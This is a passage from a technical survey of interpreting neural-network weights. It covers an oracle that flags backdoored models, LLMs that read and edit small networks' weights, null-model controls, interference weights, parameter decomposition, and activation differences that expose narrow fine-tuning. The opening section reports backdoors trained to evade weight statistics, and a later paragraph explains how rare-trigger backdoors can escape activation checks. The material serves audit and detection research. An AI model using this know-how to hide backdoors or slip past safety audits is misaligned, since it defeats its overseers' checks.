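For safety audits, Kabra and colleagues trained an oracle to answer 17 fixed questions about a model, such as "Does this model have dead neurons?" They trained it on both clean models and models with deliberate faults, such as noisy or enlarged weights. None of these models had a backdoor, but some had a fairly similar fault: they had learned to favor a particular class whenever a particular token appeared. Unlike Diff Interpretation Tuning, the method doesn't need a base model.

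The test set had 50 clean models and 50 with backdoors. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would give 0.5. The table also includes two scores computed directly from the weights for comparison.

| Type of backdoor | Overall size of the weights | Statistics of the value and output weights | Oracle |
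|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger is the first token | 0.410 | 0.927 | 0.889 |
| The same, trained to evade the statistics | 0.396 | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Trigger is the last token | 0.475 | 0.516 | 0.744 |
| Weak backdoor | 0.595 | 0.445 | 0.774 |

Across all four types, the oracle's AUROC was 0.81. In a separate test with only first-token triggers, it averaged 0.93. The value-output statistics did slightly better than the oracle on the backdoors they suited best, but no better than chance on the last two types. The oracle is therefore more useful when the type of attack is unknown.

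It still raises too many false alarms for practical use. In the test with first-token triggers, it caught 94% of the backdoored models but also flagged 20% of the clean ones. If 10 out of 1,000 models had backdoors, it would flag about 9 of them and 198 clean models.

The oracle also seems to detect statistical traces of a backdoor rather than work out what the model does. When Kabra and colleagues started from the version that had learned to simulate models, AUROC across all backdoor types fell from 0.81 to 0.73. It rose to 0.974 for first-token triggers but fell to 0.496 for weak backdoors. They leave open whether a smaller detector without a language model would do as well.

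### Naming a game from 17,253 weights

Weight Oracles need special training. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026) that OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra can read some networks without such training. Their term "weight-space programming" covers reading, writing and editing weights, but each ability needs its own evidence.

The main reading test used four small networks, each trained to play a simplified, grid-based version of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man or Freeway. Astra received each network's weights as text and had to name the game the network played, without running code or using a calculator. For Breakout, it read 17,253 weights and answered correctly with 99% confidence. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, it identified all four games.

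Astra's prompt stated what each input channel represented, such as the agent, moving objects, reward targets or obstacles (Ahmed, *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, 2026). The weights in the first layer also correspond directly to squares on the grid. Large weights for the agent in the bottom row and for reward targets in the top rows, for example, would suggest a paddle below a wall of bricks. A reader could recognize Breakout from this pattern without tracing how the network calculates its moves.

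Astra also identified the shape that a small image generator drew and the language that a tiny transformer had learned. It couldn't tell from weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users, but it succeeded once it could inspect their attention patterns. Producing attention patterns requires running the models, so this success was not weight-only. The weights and the input text together determine the attention patterns, so the first attempt failed because Astra couldn't extract the information from the weights, not because the weights lacked it.

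In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) notes that the eight experiments in the report differ greatly in strength. Some cover thousands of trials, and others rest on three or four correct answers to toy problems. The game test includes only four networks, all for well-known games. Maier credits Takehi and colleagues with releasing the complete logs, which lets others repeat the tests.

Simon Willison, a software developer, did so the next day on a laptop with Qwen 3.8 27B, a much smaller open model. He used the original prompts and checked that they were identical apart from the weights (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*).

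| Game | Qwen's answer | Stated confidence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | correct | 88% | 52 minutes |
| Pong | correct | 75% | 65 minutes |
| Pac-Man | correct | 72% | 46 minutes |
| Freeway | unfinished when Willison published | – | – |

Another open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, recognized Breakout in under ten minutes, so the ability is not unique to Astra. But the trial doesn't show whether either model could read other kinds of network, because Willison used the same networks and channel labels. Qwen's answers suggest how it reached them. It described Breakout's agent as a paddle in the bottom row with reward targets in the top rows, and Pong's agent as a vertical paddle on the right.

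### Repairing a language model

The best-known result in the report is a repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often repeats the same reasoning without reaching an answer. Its developers mention this problem in its documentation. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to improve the model's mathematics without gradient-based training, and Astra changed 131,072 of the model's roughly 800 million weights, or 0.016%.

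According to *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, Astra used Python to examine the weights and tested the model on training problems. Astra traced the loops to a direction in the weights of layers 15 and 19 and adjusted it. The text-generation settings were the same before and after the edit.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
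| Answers cut off at 32,768 tokens | 93% | 33.1% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21% | 62.3% |

Most of the improvement probably came from letting the model finish its answers. The share of MATH-500 answers that ended before the limit rose by about 60 percentage points, and the score rose by about 40. The gain on IFEval also fits this explanation, because a loop can ruin an answer on any subject.

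In a similar attempt on Gemma 3 270M, another small model, Astra couldn't significantly improve the model's mathematics. Gemma rarely got stuck in loops, and the iXBT article explains that its ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause to remove. The experiments therefore show that Astra can find and fix a particular fault, but not that it can add mathematical ability by editing weights.

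The repair is also weak evidence about reading weights, because Astra had much more than the file to work with. Инк reports that the successful session took about 20.3 hours and included calculations, tests and feedback, so a useful edit could come from repeated testing as well as from understanding the weights.

Critics focused on this distinction. According to Willison, Matthew Honnibal, creator of the language-processing library spaCy, called the report misleading because it conflates what models can do with and without tools. Sean Goedecke analyzed the Qwen repair and argued that Astra took the same steps as a human machine-learning researcher. This weakens the idea that Astra has a new way of understanding weights, though the repair is still real. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times that Astra probably has these abilities only because its training included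 earlier experiments by people.

Writing a network from scratch is a different task, because there are no existing weights to read. Astra wrote small game-playing networks that beat networks trained for 100 million steps. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) had Claude Fable 5.2 set all 5,994 weights of a digit classifier using hand-designed techniques from before deep learning, without fitting the weights to data. Someone who chooses weights this way already knows what each part of the network is for, while someone reading a trained network has to work it out.

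### Separating reading from recognition

A language model can get an answer right partly from prior knowledge. A network that takes 32-by-32-pixel color images and has ten outputs has the same dimensions as many networks trained on CIFAR-10, so a language model could guess the dataset without reading the weights. Ahmed used Claude Opus 5.5 to test how much this matters.

Ahmed trained image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each on five datasets. Claude received all the weights as text, rounded to three decimal places, along with a description of the layers. It had no tools, and the prompt didn't name the dataset or the classes. Each question went to a new session.

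Ahmed also altered a CIFAR-10 network in two ways. The first moved the classes to different output numbers, which leaves the network equally accurate once the labels are renumbered to match. The second scrambled the values within each weight array, which destroyed what the network had learned.

| Training data | Network's accuracy | Claude's answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82% | CIFAR-10 | 90% |
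| CIFAR-10, outputs reordered | 82% | CIFAR-10 | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, weights shuffled | 8% | CIFAR-10 as a best guess | 45% |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters), two networks | 98% | MNIST (handwritten digits), both times | 80%, 85% |
| Cats and dogs, two networks | 88% | CIFAKE (real and AI-made pictures); Cats vs Dogs | 30%, 35% |
| Fast food, three networks | 53–58% | CIFAR-10, all three times | 45–60% |
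| SAT-6 (satellite images) | 99.6% | animal photos from CIFAR-10 | 70% |

The reordered network gives the clearest evidence that Claude relied on CIFAR-10's standard class order. That order puts vehicles at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 and animals at the other six. Many of the output layer's weights have opposite signs for the two groups. Ahmed moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, and Claude correctly found that these four now belonged together. But it still assigned meanings from the standard order, and all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong. For example, it mistook automobile and truck for deer and horse. If Claude had worked out the classes from the features the network detects, the new order shouldn't have affected its answers.

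The shuffled network shows that Claude can answer from prior knowledge without usable evidence. Claude noticed that the split between vehicles and animals was missing and lowered its confidence, but it didn't notice that the network had been shuffled. It said its guess "relies partly on it being the most common dataset." Shuffling removes the patterns that any reader would need, so this is a weaker test of how Claude reads a working network.

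On SAT-6, Claude correctly linked a feature that responds to green with output 4, the output for trees. It then labelled this output "frog", in line with its mistaken belief that the network classified animals. The network was almost perfectly accurate, so poor training doesn't explain the wrong label.

### What Claude did read correctly

Claude's answers depended on the weights. Given the same prompt and the same network shape, Claude described color photographs for a CIFAR-10 network and light strokes on a dark background for a KMNIST one. Ahmed counted the quoted values in 12 sessions. Of the 164 values or groups of values Ahmed checked, 162 matched the file.

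Some of Claude's deductions were also sound. Ahmed had stopped training some networks after three updates, and Claude inferred this number from a stored statistic called the running variance. PyTorch starts it at 1. Each update keeps 90% of the old value and adds 10% of the newly measured variance. If the measured variance is close to zero, three updates leave about 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, and Claude found values near this.

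Claude also inferred, without enough evidence, that the KMNIST images were gray, although the prompt described the input as color. In gray images, the three color channels are identical, so training changes their weights by the same amount, and any difference between those weights must come from their random starting values. PyTorch draws these values from between about −0.192 and 0.192, so two weights can't start more than 0.385 apart. Claude saw no larger difference, but the differences in two of the networks trained on color photos of fast food also stayed below this limit.

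Claude was less reliable when a claim involved several layers. In one cats-and-dogs session, it examined 10 of the 78 neurons in a late layer and reported that evidence for the classes was strongest at the top of the image, which it took as a sign of heads and ears. But across all 78 neurons, the evidence was strongest in the second of four rows. In several sessions, Claude also said it had read the first and last layers closely but only sampled the middle ones. These statements are indirect evidence, because they may not accurately describe how it reached its answers.

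Ahmed concludes that Claude combined accurate local arithmetic with prior knowledge of famous datasets. Correctly naming a network's dataset is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood the network, unless the test ensures that the model couldn't have recognized the dataset from the network's shape or a standard label order.

### Why the original report still stands

Ahmed says that these results do not refute Takehi and colleagues. The study tested Claude Opus 5.5, not Astra, and ran most configurations only once. A second run with the reordered outputs might go differently, and another model might do better. Ahmed also didn't finish any editing tests, so the results are not evidence against the Qwen repair.

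The reading tasks differed too. Ahmed's networks had about seven times as many weights as the Breakout network, and their prompts identified the input channels only as red, green and blue. Claude might read the game networks correctly if given their original labels, and Astra might fail without those labels. The closest equivalent of Ahmed's reordering test would be to relabel the game networks' input channels and see whether Astra's answers follow the weights or the labels.

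Some of Ahmed's choices may have made Claude's task harder. The first version of the question asked for the name of a well-known dataset if one seemed to fit, which may have encouraged guesses such as CIFAR-10. A later version, used for SAT-6, made the name optional, but Claude still chose CIFAR-10's animals. Ahmed also prepared the KMNIST images in a way that made their background value look more like MNIST's. A separate Claude program scored the answers, without a second rater.

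Following 125,000 weights by hand in a single reply may also be impossible for any reader. Ahmed therefore proposes testing directly whether a model can trace the calculation, by giving it one input and asking for the network's exact outputs. Another proposal is to repeat the study with Python available. If Claude could then identify the satellite images by writing code to trace the middle layers, its main limitation would be unaided arithmetic.

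## Checking weight-based findings against activations

A weight-based finding describes what part of a model would do with certain inputs. Checking whether the part does this on real text requires running the model. In the three-token model, for example, head B's weights suggest that it turns "hot" into "cold". The table lists four possible tests of this claim, from weakest to strongest.

| Test | Result that would support the claim about head B | What the test can miss |
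|---|---|---|
| Agreement with recorded activations | When the head attends to "hot" in a text, it raises the score of "cold" | Later layers may cancel the head's output, or the analyst may misread the activations |
| Prediction on held-out text | A rule for when the head matters, written from some texts, also works on new ones | The new texts may resemble the old ones, and knowing when the head matters doesn't explain what it does |
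| Ablation or editing with a predicted effect | Without the head, the model gets worse at antonyms but not at other tasks | Other parts may make up for the loss, or may matter only in combination |
| Failure on a null model | The same method finds no antonym heads once the weights are shuffled | A method can pass and still misdescribe particular parts of a real model |

Each test rules out an explanation that the earlier tests leave open. Recorded activations can agree with the weights for a trivial reason, as when both sides of a MAPS comparison used the same matrices. Held-out text guards against a rule that fits only the examples it was derived from. Ablation shows whether the model depends on the part being tested, and both MAPS and SITH passed tests of this kind. A null model tests the method itself. Given Ahmed's shuffled network, Claude named a dataset even though the weights held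 no usable evidence.

### When the activations mislead

The first test uses activations as the reference, but activations need interpreting too. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to split activations into features. A language model then describes each feature from the texts that activate it. The description gets a high score if it predicts where else the feature is active.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this procedure on null models. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Among the smallest models, the random versions scored worse, so the scores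 are sometimes informative. But a high score alone doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model learned.

In a further control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that "cat" had no consistent representation. The scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that random networks score above chance because they receive the same vector for "cat" each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active on "cat" and easy to describe.

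The features of trained and random networks did differ in how many tokens they covered. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is 0 bits if all of a feature's activation falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In the random networks, it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way. But entropy doesn't measure quality either, because it was consistently high in the control with meaningless vectors.

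The autoencoder can also be at fault when the model is properly trained. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

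They then trained autoencoders on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, either normally or with some parts held at or near random values. The restricted versions scored close to the normal ones on how interpretable their features were (0.87 against 0.90), how well single features matched known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and how well they supported targeted edits (0.73 against 0.72). Each restricted version still learned its other parts, and one could also move its feature directions, as long as their cosine similarity to the random starting directions stayed at 0.8 or above. The comparison shows that fully training the restricted parts hardly improves the usual scores, but it doesn't show that trained features are meaningless.

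If a weight-based finding doesn't match an autoencoder feature, either could be wrong. A match is also weak evidence if both only reflect individual tokens. It is safer to compare the finding with something that doesn't require interpreting features, such as the vector an attention head produces or how the model's predictions change when that head is removed.

### Large connections that don't help

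Even a correct calculation from the weights can highlight connections that do nothing useful, because models fit many tokens and features into few dimensions. The residual stream of the three-token model has only two numbers, and the output vector for "the" is minus the sum of the output vectors for "hot" and "cold". A head that adds 3 to the score of "hot" and 0 to "cold" must therefore subtract 3 from "the", whether or not this improves any prediction. Such connections are called interference weights when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior.

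In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson of Anthropic looked for interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer. The model has 2.9 million weights, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 numbers. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder, a network that imitates the MLP using features that are rarely active. They then multiplied matrices to get the strength of each direct connection, such as from an input token to an output token. This gave about 331 million connections, which they call virtual weights.

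For example, the largest direct connection from the token "IN", which appears near the end of "ACETYLCHOLINE", raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens, so a faulty transcoder can't explain the result.

Turner and colleagues give each connection two scores. Effectiveness measures how much the connection changes the model's output, for better or worse. It estimates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, between the outputs with and without the connection. For a connection of strength w that leads to an output token,

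effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is the activity of the source (for an input token, 1 where it is present and 0 elsewhere) and p is the probability the model gives the output token. Suppose the source token makes up 1% of a text. A connection of strength 3 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.0000045. A connection of strength 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2 scores 0.0008, almost 180 times as much, although it is only a third as strong.

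Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when the connection is removed, so a negative value means the connection increases the loss on average. Suppose a connection raises a token's probability from 1/3 to 1/2. When that token comes next, removing the connection increases the loss by ln(3/2), or about 0.41. When another token comes next, removing it reduces the loss by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. The connection is therefore helpful overall if that token comes next more than about 42% of the time.

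The connection from "IN" to "utions" is harmful, and about a thousand times less effective than the most effective connections from "IN". Ranking these connections by effectiveness instead of strength puts "T" first and "E", the correct next token in "ACETYLCHOLINE", second. Strength isn't always misleading, since the strongest connections from a feature that responds to Chinese text lead to pieces of Chinese characters and are very helpful. But the strongest ones from a feature that responds to the ends of French words lead to Arabic script.

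Across the model, the most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful, while moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss, which started at 3.38, by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the weakest connections instead raised the loss much more. Even so, the 30% left after the first cut are about 99 million connections, 34 times the number of weights in the original model. About half the connections in a random sample were helpful on average, so discarding interference doesn't leave a model small enough to read.

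Connections can also be large but cancel each other out. One feature responds to line breaks in computer code, yet its strongest positive connections come from positions in the text. The same positions also affect the feature through attention by almost exactly the opposite amount, so the two paths together add little more than a constant. Someone who read only the direct connections would wrongly conclude that the feature tracks position.

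Other connections link features that are never active at the same time. Anthropic researchers had earlier found many of these in a sample of millions of tokens from the much larger Claude 3.5 Haiku. They suspected interference but hadn't tested it.

Neither score can be computed from the model file alone. Turner and colleagues used about 537 million tokens to estimate effectiveness and up to a billion to estimate helpfulness, and they say the method doesn't scale well to the largest models. Someone who compares two models by the largest entries in their token tables therefore risks comparing connections that help neither model.

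### Explaining one weight at a time

Connections are easier to interpret when there are fewer of them, as in weight-sparse transformers, which are trained with most weights forced to zero. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, by Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim, uses these models for a strict held-out test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled weights from the MLP layers and, for each one, looked for a short rule describing when it matters.

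One method runs the model with the weight intact and again with it set to zero, then finds the places in a text where the predictions change most. A language model, usually Gemini 3 Flash, reads these places and writes up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. One rule returns true when the current token is "import" or "from".

The first test of a rule restores a zeroed weight only where the rule is true. The share of the damage from zeroing the weight that this undoes is called recovery. The second test restores the weight only where the rule is false, and the share of the damage undone is called inverse. The rule's score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse.

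Suppose zeroing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it where the rule is true lowers the loss to 2.001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.008, inverse is 0.2. The score is 0.8, which passes the threshold of 0.75. A rule must also be true in no more than half of all places. A rule that picks places at random scores roughly the share of places it picks, so this limit keeps a random rule's score to about 0.5 or less.

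Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then scored the best rule for each weight on new text from the same source. In the strictest version, they used ten separate samples and counted a weight only if its average score passed and was clearly distinguishable from an uninterpretable weight's. The table gives the share of non-zero weights that passed.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
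|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model of Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model of the same stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives the interpretable share of weights in sparse models as 12% to 31%, which matches none of these columns. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, which appears to be another abstract of the same work, gives 17% to 35%, in line with the test on one new sample. The strictest test supports a lower figure of about 10% to 15%.

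The comparison with dense models is more reliable than any single rate. Using another language model to write the rules changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the four models ranked in the same order. The held-out test mattered most for the dense models. In Pythia-70M, about half of the variation in scores between weights came from the choice of text sample, compared with 10% to 15% in the sparse models.

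The method shows when a weight matters but not what it does. Its rules use only nearby tokens, which can hide a weight's role. For example, one weight in the Python model helps stop it from closing a string too early. The best rule based on only the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When rules could also use the previous eight tokens, the score rose to 0.83. The rates may therefore be too low for weights with more complex roles.

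Sparse training doesn't guarantee that a small, readable explanation is correct. Turner and colleagues report that Drori, who trained the two story models, found that small circuits taken from weight-sparse models can be unfaithful to what the model computes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's controls are also trained networks. A sparse network with shuffled weights would be a better null model, because it would show how often the procedure finds convincing rules in a network with no learned structure.

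These results also bear on whether neurons are sensible units for comparing models. One neuron in the sparse story model seems to detect verbs of speech, such as "whispered" and "announced". But it has 86 non-zero input weights, and the 20 with the largest effects fall into five groups. Some groups make the neuron respond to verbs of speech, others stop it from responding to words such as "thought" and "would", and others react to punctuation. Some of these weights fail the threshold on their own, so the grouping depends partly on judgment. Still, two neurons could both fit the label "speech verbs" but have quite different weights, so an analyst who matches neurons by label should compare their weights as well.

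### Removing parts in every combination

Parameter decomposition looks for better units of analysis than neurons or single weights. It splits each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes another. Unlike SVD, it can produce more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, and their directions needn't be perpendicular. The pieces are made of weights, but finding them takes a great many forward passes, so the method uses both weights and activations.

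*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) splits a weight matrix into pieces that add up to the original, with as few as possible needed for any one input. A small network estimates each piece's importance g for the current input, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies the piece by a random number between g and 1, so a piece with g = 1 stays intact, while a piece with g = 0 can shrink by any amount or disappear. Training penalizes both changes in the model's output and high values of g, so a piece can keep a high g only if the model needs it for that input.

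SPD removes pieces by random amounts because removing everything "unimportant" at once can hide a mistake. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a token's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both look unimportant, even though removing only one would change it by 5. SPD tries many partial removals, so it has a chance of catching such pairs. It recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models.

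Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, scaled the approach up to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their version, VPD, uses random removals and also searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage. They split 24 matrices into about 10,000 pieces that the model uses, and it needs an average of 205 of them at each position in a text. When they allowed for more pieces, the number in use stayed about the same, which suggests that the method doesn't keep producing narrower ones.

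The pieces don't fully account for the model. Keeping only those marked as important raised the loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model had reached those losses after only 8% to 12% of its training. Removing only pieces marked as unimportant could also ruin the output when a longer search was used to find damaging combinations.

A convincing ablation test can mislead about which parts of a model produce a prediction. In an example from Braun and colleagues, the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost" with a probability of 0.586. With all but six pieces of the model switched off, the probability rises to 0.895. The six pieces also make sense: some carry the information that a princess is female, and others respond to the verb "lost". But when the researchers switched some of the other pieces back on, in the most damaging combination they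 could find, the probability fell below 0.0005. Selecting pieces with such attacks in mind gave a set of 150, which kept the probability at 0.443.

The six pieces can produce the answer, but they don't explain how the whole model arrives at it. Many other studies identify a small part of a network by switching off everything else, and Braun and colleagues think those studies' results probably have the same weakness. But requiring an explanation to survive every possible combination would be too strict, because a thorough search can exploit interference that never matters in normal use. Braun and colleagues don't yet know how much robustness to require.

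Another check is to edit the model and see whether its output changes as predicted. Braun and colleagues found a piece that responds to the eyes of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They predicted that changing its output direction would make the model finish emoticons with "o", for a surprised face, and it did. Goodfire, the company behind the research, presents this in its *Paper Summary* as a sign that VPD identifies real mechanisms. The evidence is limited because the researchers picked a case that looked easy. LoRA adapters trained on 947 examples also made the same change with fewer side effects. Adapters trained on only ten examples disturbed the surrounding text less than the edit did, but disturbed other text more.

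VPD also gives reason to doubt that attention heads are the right units for comparing models. In one layer, a single pair of query and key pieces directs attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing the pair's contribution eliminated this attention in every head that had a substantial amount of it. Comparing two models head by head could therefore split one mechanism into several apparently unrelated parts.

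### What activation differences reveal

Anyone who can run both a base model and its fine-tuned version can simply subtract their activations instead of their weights. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) gave both models the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the five positions, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer residual streams across the texts.

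They interpreted these averages by using the model itself to translate each one into tokens, and by adding each one to the fine-tuned model's activations while it wrote. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When they asked this model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, adding the average made it promote high-growth stocks instead.

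Minder and colleagues then had GPT-5 use this information to work out what each of 33 models had been fine-tuned to do. The models had learned things like false facts, bad medical advice or a secret word for a guessing game. A second language model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

| Information available to GPT-5 | Broad purpose identified (grade 2 or higher) | Important details identified (grade 4 or higher) |
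|---|---|---|
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and 5 questions to both models | 91% | 30% |
| 50 questions to both models, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

These results are the baseline for judging a weight-only method. The activation method computes the differences from only about 50,000 tokens of text per model, without labelled examples. In contrast, translating adapter weights directly into tokens gave unspecific results in *From LoRA to Language*, and Diff Interpretation Tuning had to be trained on thousands of fine-tuned models.

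The method works best when the training is narrow. Minder and colleagues think that when all the examples share a topic, a model can reduce its loss by representing that topic all the time, even on unrelated text. To test this, they found the average difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations, then replaced the fine-tuned model's component along that direction with the base model's. All three models they tried then predicted the fine-tuning data less well. Two of them predicted ordinary text better, as one would expect if they had overfitted.

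Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the trace considerably, even at one ordinary example for every ten special ones. With equal amounts of each, GPT-5 no longer averaged a grade above 2. Broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no readable trace. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that models with deliberately planted behaviors may be unrealistically easy to analyze. The same concern applies to WeightWatch and other weight-based methods tested mainly on such models.

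Weight differences can reveal a change that ordinary text doesn't trigger. In the earlier rank-one example, fine-tuning added ΔW, with rows (0, 3) and (0, 4). If the average activation on ordinary text is the row vector (0.8, −0.6), multiplying it by ΔW gives (0, 0), so the average activation difference at that matrix is zero. But SVD of ΔW still finds the input direction (0.6, 0.8) and the output it produces. A backdoor with a rare trigger could behave this way, although identifying the trigger would probably still require running the model, as WeightWatch does.

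### Using published activation records

Some checks don't require a new run because other people have published activations. The public website Neuronpedia has searchable activation records for some open models. A typical entry shows the texts that most strongly activate a neuron or an autoencoder feature, often with an automatically written label. Goodfire published similar examples for the pieces that VPD found.

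These records are enough for the first test. If a neuron's input weights suggest that it responds to temperature words, an analyst can look up the neuron and check whether such words appear in its top examples. If the analyst writes down the prediction before opening the record, this is also a simple held-out test. The example texts are better evidence than the labels, since Heap and colleagues showed that automatic descriptions can score well even for random networks.

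Lists of top examples can't show whether two features are ever active together, which matters for spotting interference weights. An analyst would need records of both features on the same tokens. The average of s² p(1 − p), from Turner and colleagues' formula, would be a more compact record. It doesn't include the connection's strength, so one pass through a large text collection is enough to calculate it for every pair of source and output token. If a developer published these averages, anyone with the model file could calculate how effective the model's direct connections to output tokens are without running the model.

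An activation record describes only the model and texts that produced it. Fine-tuning can change what a neuron responds to, so a base model's records may not apply to models fine-tuned from it. Records of normal runs also can't replace ablation, because they don't show what the model would have predicted with a part removed.

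## Comparing models of very different sizes

Developers often release one design in several sizes, and an analyst who has studied the smallest may want to know whether the findings hold for the largest. Bigger models usually have a wider residual stream, more layers and more attention heads, and some replace each MLP with a set of experts. Each difference makes some comparisons undefined and biases others. The biased comparisons are more likely to mislead because they produce normal-looking numbers, whereas an undefined one, such as subtracting matrices of different sizes, fails.

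| What differs | Undefined comparisons | Biased comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the residual stream | subtracting weights, cosines between singular vectors | norms, largest singular values, effective rank |
| Number of layers | pairing every layer with the one of the same number | averages over layers |
| Shape of a matrix | subtracting weights | tail exponent |
| Number of heads | pairing heads one to one | highest score of any head, number of heads above a threshold |
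| Number of experts | pairing an expert with an ordinary MLP | averages over experts, parameter count |

As with relation scores, a model with more heads has more chances of a high score by luck. This biases comparisons of each model's best head, but not comparisons of the share of heads that pass a threshold.

### Width and the size of singular values

During training, each update adds a correction to the weights, whose size depends on the learning rate η, while weight decay λ shrinks the weights. After enough steps the two effects balance. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning*, measured where this balance settles in Llama-style models. At a fixed width, all the singular values were proportional to √(η/λ), and the shape of the spectrum hardly changed. Across models of different width d, the largest singular values roughly followed

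σ ∝ √(η/λ) × d^0.75

Their models ranged in width from 256 to 2,048. How much the largest singular values grow over this range depends on how the developer adjusts the training settings.

| Settings in the model eight times as wide | Largest singular values |
|---|---|
| Same learning rate, same weight decay | 4.8 times as large |
| Learning rate divided by 8, same weight decay | 1.7 times as large |
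| Learning rate divided by 8, weight decay multiplied by √8 | about the same |

Fan and colleagues recommend the rule in the last row to developers. They also saw the d^0.75 pattern in a small network trained on random inputs and random error signals, where there was nothing to learn. A wide model's larger norms are therefore poor evidence that it learned more than a narrow one. The exact factor may not apply to much bigger models, since the largest model they tested had about 500 million parameters.

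The maximum effective rank of a matrix grows with its size. An analyst computes effective rank by dividing each singular value by the sum of them all, taking the entropy of the resulting shares, and exponentiating it. For the singular values 10 and 5, the shares are 2/3 and 1/3, and the effective rank is 1.89 out of a possible 2. A matrix with 4,096 singular values can have an effective rank as high as 4,096, so the analyst should at least divide by the maximum before comparing models of different widths.

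### How a matrix's shape changes its tail

The tail exponent α depends on a matrix's shape but not its scale. In the earlier Marchenko–Pastur example, the eigenvalues of a random 4:1 matrix lay between 0.25 and 2.25. For a square matrix with the same kind of entries, also scaled by its longer side, they lie between 0 and 4. This wider spread makes the square matrix's fitted tail look heavier.

If an analyst applies the Hill estimator to the larger half of the eigenvalues, as Zhang and colleagues did for their spectral signatures, the Marchenko–Pastur law implies an α of about 2.1 for a large square random matrix and about 3.5 for one with a 4:1 aspect ratio. Both values fall within the range that many researchers consider healthy, although neither matrix has been trained.

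Making a model wider doesn't always change the proportions of its matrices. GPT-2's MLP matrices have a 4:1 ratio at every size, so this bias largely cancels when comparing them. The bias matters more when comparing different designs. Llama-2-7B's key matrices are 4,096 by 4,096, while Llama-3.1-8B's have only 1,024 columns because several query heads share each key head. A higher α for the newer model's key matrices could come entirely from this change. Embedding matrices also change proportions within a series if the vocabulary stays the same while the width grows.

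*Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (Hu, Goel and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the problem in untrained image-recognition networks. The usual method gave some layers a much higher α than others, even though none had been trained. Widening the networks made the last layer's matrix more elongated and raised its α.

### Sampling pieces of equal shape

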